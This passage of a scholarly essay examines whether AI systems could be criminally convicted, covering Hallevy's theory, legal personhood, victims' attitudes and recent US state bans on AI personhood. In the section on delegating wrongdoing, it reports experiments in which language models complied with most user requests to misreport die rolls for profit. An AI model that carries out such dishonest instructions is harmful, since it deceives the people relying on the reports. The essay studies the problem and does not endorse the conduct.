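These sentences are hard to distinguish from repair or recall. When a car maker recalls a model with faulty brakes, it takes the cars off the road, repairs those it can and scraps the rest, and nobody has to prove intent. If a sentence is meant only to correct a machine and stop it doing harm, a regulator could order the same measures without a trial about mens rea.

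The fixed-term ban differs from a recall, but it is hard to justify on Hallevy's terms. Suppose a court bans a medical system for two years because it negligently killed a patient. The rest of the ban protects nobody if engineers correct the fault in a week, and if they haven't corrected it after two years, the system should not go back to work. A human offender's sentence is set partly by how serious the crime was, but that is a retributive idea, and Hallevy has just conceded that retribution has no use here.

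Hallevy could say that a conviction, unlike a product recall, publicly condemns the wrong, which is probably the most important difference between them. But the condemnation comes from the verdict, whatever the sentence, and is fitting only if the machine can deserve it.

### Punishment without suffering

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". If a machine can't find anything unpleasant, perhaps nothing a court does to it is punishment. Abbott and Sarch reply that, under Hart's definition, the consequences only have to be normally considered unpleasant. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, wanted to go to prison to further his political aims, but his imprisonment was still punishment. They suggest that being shut down may likewise be normally unpleasant, even if a particular offender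 doesn't mind it. But Breivik was an exception among humans, who normally hate prison. If no machine feels anything, shutdown isn't normally unpleasant for machines.

Abbott and Sarch also suggest that punishment could damage a machine's interests even if the machine feels nothing. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that living things can do well or badly by the standards of their own kind, so drought is bad for an oak tree even though the tree feels nothing. An AI system also has characteristic functions, and might have interests in this limited sense. But Joel Feinberg held that only beings with some capacity for belief and desire have real interests. Abbott and Sarch don't decide between these views. Foot's view would not help Hallevy much, though, because retraining a faulty system so that it works properly would be good for it.

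Abbott and Sarch think a stronger reply may be that a court could convict an AI system without punishing it. Owners or users who had agreed in advance to take responsibility for the system could bear the sentence instead. This fits Hallevy's claim about criminal liability better than his own list of sentences does. But the conviction would need its own justification, since the machine would suffer no consequence.

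Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argues that a robot could be blameworthy even if it felt no pain. In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In Cogley's version, the aircraft may have done this because enemy soldiers had recently faked a surrender and then attacked. Human criticism triggers an internal state in the robot that he calls "machine guilt", which represents that it did wrong and how badly, and leads it to revise its judgments of what to do. Cogley says that whether we should punish such a robot depends on why we think it reasonable to punish humans.

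If a robot had machine guilt, rehabilitating it would look less like repair, because it would be responding to moral criticism. But if criticism is enough to change its behaviour, it is unclear what a criminal sentence would add. Punishing this robot also wouldn't satisfy retributivists who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, because it can't suffer.

### What victims want

Mulligan argues for punishing robots for the sake of the people they hurt. She distinguishes retribution, which concerns what the wrongdoer deserves, from revenge, which also involves the victim's personal wish to get even. In her view, revenge aims at satisfaction, which restores the victim's standing after the wrong and doesn't require the robot to be blameworthy.

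She imagines a gardening robot that learns to break windows instead of pruning bushes, for reasons its programmers can't explain. She argues that the robot is then the cause of the damage in the ordinary legal sense, and that victims can't choose to get satisfaction from punishing someone else. She adds that the law could even hand the robot over to the victim, who might hit it with a baseball bat. Ying Hu makes the milder claim that labelling a robot a criminal can ease the emotional harm to its victims.

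Some of Mulligan's own evidence counts against the baseball bat. She cites research suggesting that revenge can prolong bad feelings, and that it satisfies people when the offender recognises why they are being made to suffer. A robot may be unable to show that recognition in a way people appreciate, so she wants an official process to supply it. But courts can acknowledge a wrong with almost no punishment. In 2017 the singer Taylor Swift was awarded a symbolic dollar when she won a case against a radio presenter who had groped her. If victims mainly need acknowledgement, an inquest or public inquiry could establish what a robot did to them without declaring it guilty.

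Experiments suggest that many people want to punish AI. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, surveyed 3,315 people in the United States. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human causing harm in medicine or war, either under supervision or alone. On a four-point scale, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans.

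But most participants didn't expect punishing a machine to work. On a five-point scale centred on zero, their average scores were −0.89 for whether it would achieve retribution, −0.75 for whether it would deter the machine, and +0.55 for whether it would reform it. They also opposed letting machines own assets that a court could take away, or have the physical independence that a criminal sentence could restrict. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to be demographically representative, produced similar results. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed.

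Lima and colleagues suggest that people may want to punish AI because they want to reform it, but their data offer little support for this. Participants who thought punishment would reform a machine were no keener to punish it (correlation of −0.02), while those who thought it would achieve retribution or deterrence were keener (0.28 and 0.34). The wish to punish AI may therefore be partly retributive, which is consistent with Danaher's argument.

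Cogley thinks that punishing a robot could satisfy people, and cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told players they had lost a game. 65 per cent of the players held it at least partly accountable, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable for anything. But holding a robot accountable is different from feeling that justice has been done once it is punished.

Eng and Yam tested that feeling directly in more recent experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*. People saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them, but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than when they punished humans. Follow-up studies replicated only some of the findings. Mulligan wants to punish robots because it would satisfy people, so the results still count against her proposal.

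They don't refute it, because in the cases that trouble Danaher there is no guilty human to punish instead. A better test would compare punishing the machine against a recall, a public inquiry or a penalty for the manufacturer. Lima and colleagues found that people also wanted to punish the manufacturer and others connected with the machine, but left open whether punishing them would weaken people's wish to punish the machine.

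## Whether people could hide behind a guilty AI

Even if convicting a machine satisfied victims, it could still do harm by letting the people who built or used the machine go free.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant raised this worry about a proposal to change civil law. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding, and it concerned compensation for damage, not crime. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. But the objection still matters to Hallevy's case, because if a machine can be held liable for damage in place of its makers, it might also take the blame for their crimes.

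### The case against electronic persons

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's argument goes like this:

1. Legal personhood is a fiction. A legal system makes something a person by giving it rights and duties, whatever the thing is like in itself.
2. Personhood comes in parts, so an entity can have some rights and duties without the rest.
3. A legal system should grant personhood only where this serves its purposes, which are mainly human ones.
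4. AI persons would let people escape responsibility, or would violate people's rights with nobody to answer for it.
5. No moral need outweighs these costs.
6. So lawmakers should not make AI systems legal persons.

The first two premises are fairly safe. Companies can sign contracts, and New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person, mainly so that nobody can own it. The purposes in the third premise are to advance the material interests of the persons the law recognises and to enforce weighty moral rights, with humans taking priority when equally weighty rights conflict. The argument for the fifth is that no plausible test shows today's robots to have moral rights, and that nobody has to build robots that would have them.

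The fourth premise depends on the difference between having a legal duty and being made to fulfil it. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect, which works because anyone in the country may sue on nature's behalf. In 2011 some Ecuadorians did so and stopped a provincial government from expanding a road that was damaging a watershed. Duties need a similar means of enforcement. The International Court of Justice advised in the late 1940s that the United Nations could bring legal claims, but establishing that the UN was answerable for its own breaches took another half-century, and there is still no reliable way to sue it.

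### The Tin Council and the empty account

Their main warning is the case of the International Tin Council, which a group of states set up and used to try to corner the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily, and when the price of tin collapsed, it could not repay its lenders. The lenders tried to recover the money from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their claims because they had contracted with the Council, not with its members.

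Courts can sometimes avoid this result by veil-piercing, which means looking past an artificial person to the people behind it. In 1926 an international tribunal did something similar when it dealt with the individual members of the Cayuga, a Native American people who had legal personality in New York but not in international law. But the treaty that set up the tribunal required it to apply principles of fairness, and the judges in the Tin Council case found no comparable rule. Judges rarely pierce the veil even where the law allows it, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant quote two American scholars who compared the practice to lightning.

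With an autonomous robot, there may also be no person behind it for a court to hold liable, so the robot itself would have to pay. Lawmakers could require its makers to put money in an account for it, but once that money ran out, the next victim would get nothing. By contrast, a court can still imprison a bankrupt human or make him apologize.

The Tin Council's lenders could have asked the states for a guarantee before lending. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no such chance to protect herself beforehand, so she needs more protection than they did. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would probably ensure she was paid even if the robot's account were empty. But an owner can insure a robot that isn't a legal person, so the need for insurance is hardly an argument for personhood.

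### Whether AI should never become a person

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant end by calling for a legal system in which AI systems "never become persons, either in law or fact". Their argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong. They weigh drawbacks against benefits, and concede that the benefits could in theory be greater and that very careful planning might produce ways to hold robots to their duties. Given such a plan, the same reasoning could favour it. And if personhood comes in parts, lawmakers can judge each part separately. For example, an AI system with one legal duty and no right to borrow could not repeat the Tin Council's collapse.

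Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's argument about incentives gives better support for a flat ban. They expect people to start exploiting the idea as soon as lawmakers seem willing to consider it. If legislators are bad at telling a sound plan from a disguised liability shield, a simple prohibition may work better than case-by-case judgment. But this depends on how often legislators would get it wrong, which nobody has estimated. A permanent ban would also be hard to defend if somebody built a machine with moral rights, since Bryson, Diamantis and Grant count enforcing weighty moral rights among the law's purposes.

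### What carries over to criminal law

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant adopt a definition on which imposing a legal duty on something gives it legal personality. By that definition, an AI system that courts could convict under Hallevy's direct liability model would be a legal person at least to that extent, even though the model doesn't require robots to own property or sign contracts.

Criminal law, however, doesn't shield people in this way. A debt normally belongs only to whoever signed the contract, which is why the Tin Council's lenders couldn't collect from its member states. But several people can be guilty of the same crime, and convicting one bank robber doesn't clear the other. Likewise, a director who commits fraud through a company is himself guilty, so the prosecutor doesn't need to pierce the corporate veil. Hallevy can therefore say that convicting a machine would leave its programmer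 as guilty as before.

Ying Hu agrees that a robot's liability would not absolve its manufacturer, trainer or owner. She adds that prosecuting the robot might help identify the people at fault. If a robot had to explain why it concealed a safety defect, for instance, its answer might reveal that a manager had trained it to do so. But investigators could examine the robot's records without putting it on trial, so Hu needs to show that a prosecution would uncover more than an ordinary inquiry.

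A more serious problem for both of them is that guilty people go free if nobody prosecutes them. Prosecutors have limited time and money, and convicting the AI alone may satisfy the public. Danaher warns that makers might even design robots to attract blame.

Suppose a trader can make $100,000 by having an AI system manipulate a market, with a 50 per cent chance that a court will fine him $400,000. His expected fine is $200,000, which is more than he would make, so the crime doesn't pay. Now suppose that courts begin to convict AI systems, and that in three of every five cases in which a court would have fined the trader, it convicts the AI system instead.

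| What the courts do | Trader's chance of paying | Average cost to him | Does the crime pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict only people | 50% | $200,000 | No |
| Convict the AI instead in three cases of five | 20% | $80,000 | Yes |
| Convict the AI as well | 50% | $200,000 | No |

With these figures, the crime is profitable once machines replace people in more than half of the cases. If robot trials exposed more culprits, as Hu hopes, and raised the basic chance of a fine to 60 per cent, that threshold would rise only to about 58 per cent. Destroying the guilty machine wouldn't help much either. If the trader had to spend $50,000 on a new one each time the machine took his place, his average cost would rise by $15,000 to $95,000, still less than his gain. He would lose almost nothing if he had kept a copy of the software.

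Hallevy's reply works if machines are convicted in addition to people, but writing that into the law wouldn't guarantee that prosecutors and juries act accordingly.

### Experiments on delegating wrongdoing

Nobody can measure the replacement rate until courts start convicting machines, but a laboratory experiment offers some indirect evidence. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) report that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. They did so without any law that makes machines guilty, which suggests that people can already hide behind machines to some extent. Professional prosecutors might be harder to distract than the participants in the experiment.

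Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who delegate tasks to AI. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned between one and six cents for each, depending on the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine report them. Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, gave very similar results.

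| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the lie, but they don't seem to have sought out ways to avoid spelling it out. In the second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half did so whichever method was offered. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

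The machines complied far more often than human agents, however, even though the humans earned more by complying. Three of the four language models tested carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth carried out 79 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting added to the end of each user's instructions. A company that leaves out such an easy and effective safeguard may itself be at fault for what follows.

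These results point to a way of hiding behind AI that Hallevy's reply overlooks. Someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves much less evidence of intent than someone who tells a machine to report a six every time. A prosecutor might therefore convict the machine of fraud and settle for a lesser charge against the person, or none. Both would be legally liable, but the machine would take most of the blame. The results don't show that convicting AI would lead to more crime, since the participants had no reason to fear prosecution.

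### Rights that follow from liability

Abbott and Sarch list four possible drawbacks of punishing AI. A conviction may cause conceptual confusion by encouraging people to think of a machine as something it isn't. It may also have expressive costs, because the law could send the wrong message about who or what deserves condemnation. Spillover occurs when the punishment harms innocent people, such as a hospital's patients when a court shuts down its diagnostic system. The last drawback is "rights creep", in which an entity that gains one kind of legal recognition later acquires more.

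The "deal" that Hallevy describes for companies, in which criminal liability comes with basic rights, raises the same concern. If AI systems got the same deal, they could presumably own property, and a fraudster could put his money in a machine's name before his victims could claim it. The result would be much like the Tin Council case, but deliberate.

Such a deal isn't inevitable, because a legislature could give AI systems duties and no property rights. But a criminal trial would be strange if nobody could speak for the accused, challenge the evidence or appeal, so even a minimal scheme would probably need some procedural rights. The history of companies suggests that AI systems could then gain more rights. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant thought that the US Supreme Court was moving towards giving companies nearly every constitutional right, with rare exceptions such as the right against self-incrimination.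 Companies had rich owners who paid lawyers to argue for those rights, and AI systems would have such owners too.

### Alternatives to convicting the machine

Abbott and Sarch would rather make modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and perhaps expand civil liability. They illustrate the problem with Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace as part of an art project. By 2015 it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, but later returned everything except the drugs.

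The artists were easy to find, and they had sent the program to a market known for illegal goods. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a version that buys necessities for student rooms, learns to look beyond Amazon and eventually orders Ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. There may be nobody to convict under existing criminal law. A legislature could make it a crime to release a shopping program without reasonable checks against illegal purchases, which would cover careless developers. If the developers had taken every reasonable care, civil law could still require somebody to pay for any damage without labelling anyone a criminal.

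Mihailis Diamantis addresses a similar problem for companies in *Employed Algorithms* (2023). He points out that the usual rules hold companies responsible for what their employees do, so a company may be able to reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. He proposes that the law treat an algorithm as an employee, for liability purposes only, if the company has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable when the algorithm breaks the law, as it would be for a human employee.

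Like Hallevy, Diamantis starts from the idea that the law can treat a machine's conduct as wrongdoing, but Diamantis would convict the company. This removes the reward for automating a crime. His scheme works less well for open-source software that no company controls. A business could also try to avoid liability by setting up a small subsidiary with no assets to "employ" the algorithm, though courts have long experience with that tactic.

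### What courts and legislatures have done

So far, "the AI did it" has not worked as an excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger booked flights after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and the tribunal ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

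The phrase "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's position on its chatbot, though reports of the case often attribute it to the airline. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". If that were right, it wouldn't have been liable for information from its human staff either.

California has gone further and banned the excuse in civil cases. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), reported no known case of a defendant using the argument successfully. Business groups objected that the bill might keep out relevant evidence about causation or foreseeability, and the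 final text expressly lets defendants present such evidence.

Defendants may also point to the fault of "any other person or entity". This is harmless as long as the law treats AI systems as things. If courts started to find AI systems guilty, a company might argue that its system was such an entity and use the excuse again. The ban also applies only to civil claims. In a criminal trial, a developer can still say that the system did something he neither intended nor could have foreseen, and he should be able to say so, because it may be true.

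Other states have legislated on personhood itself. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2022) bars personhood for AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It doesn't define personhood, and it is in a part of the code about civil lawsuits, so its effect on criminal trials is uncertain. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) is clearer because it forbids courts and other state bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, and defines personhood in terms of legal rights and obligations. A Utah court that convicted an AI system would arguably be recognising a legal obligation that the statute rules out.

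North Dakota's legislators removed such a ban from their bill before passing it, according to Liebman (2026) in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, though some lists of bans include the state. Tennessee did adopt a ban in April 2026. The word "person" in the state's code no longer covers AI, software or any machine, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), a bill-tracker entry. Since criminal statutes usually set out what a "person" must not do, this change of definition may be the most direct obstacle to Hallevy's proposal. He said that convicting AI would follow if the law's basic definitions stayed the same.

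Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, though LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no action after April. The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor wants to stop people from using AI to "avoid accountability", which is essentially Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's argument.

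The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of these state measures has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma could have made its ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. A cost-benefit argument supports a renewable ban better than a permanent one, because the costs and benefits may change. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law as a breach of the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

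A ban on AI personhood also leaves people free to use the most familiar liability shield, a registered company that stands between them and their software. Idaho's statute expressly preserves the status of existing companies, and Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that the ban conflicts with the legal personhood of "autonomous corporations" run through AI.
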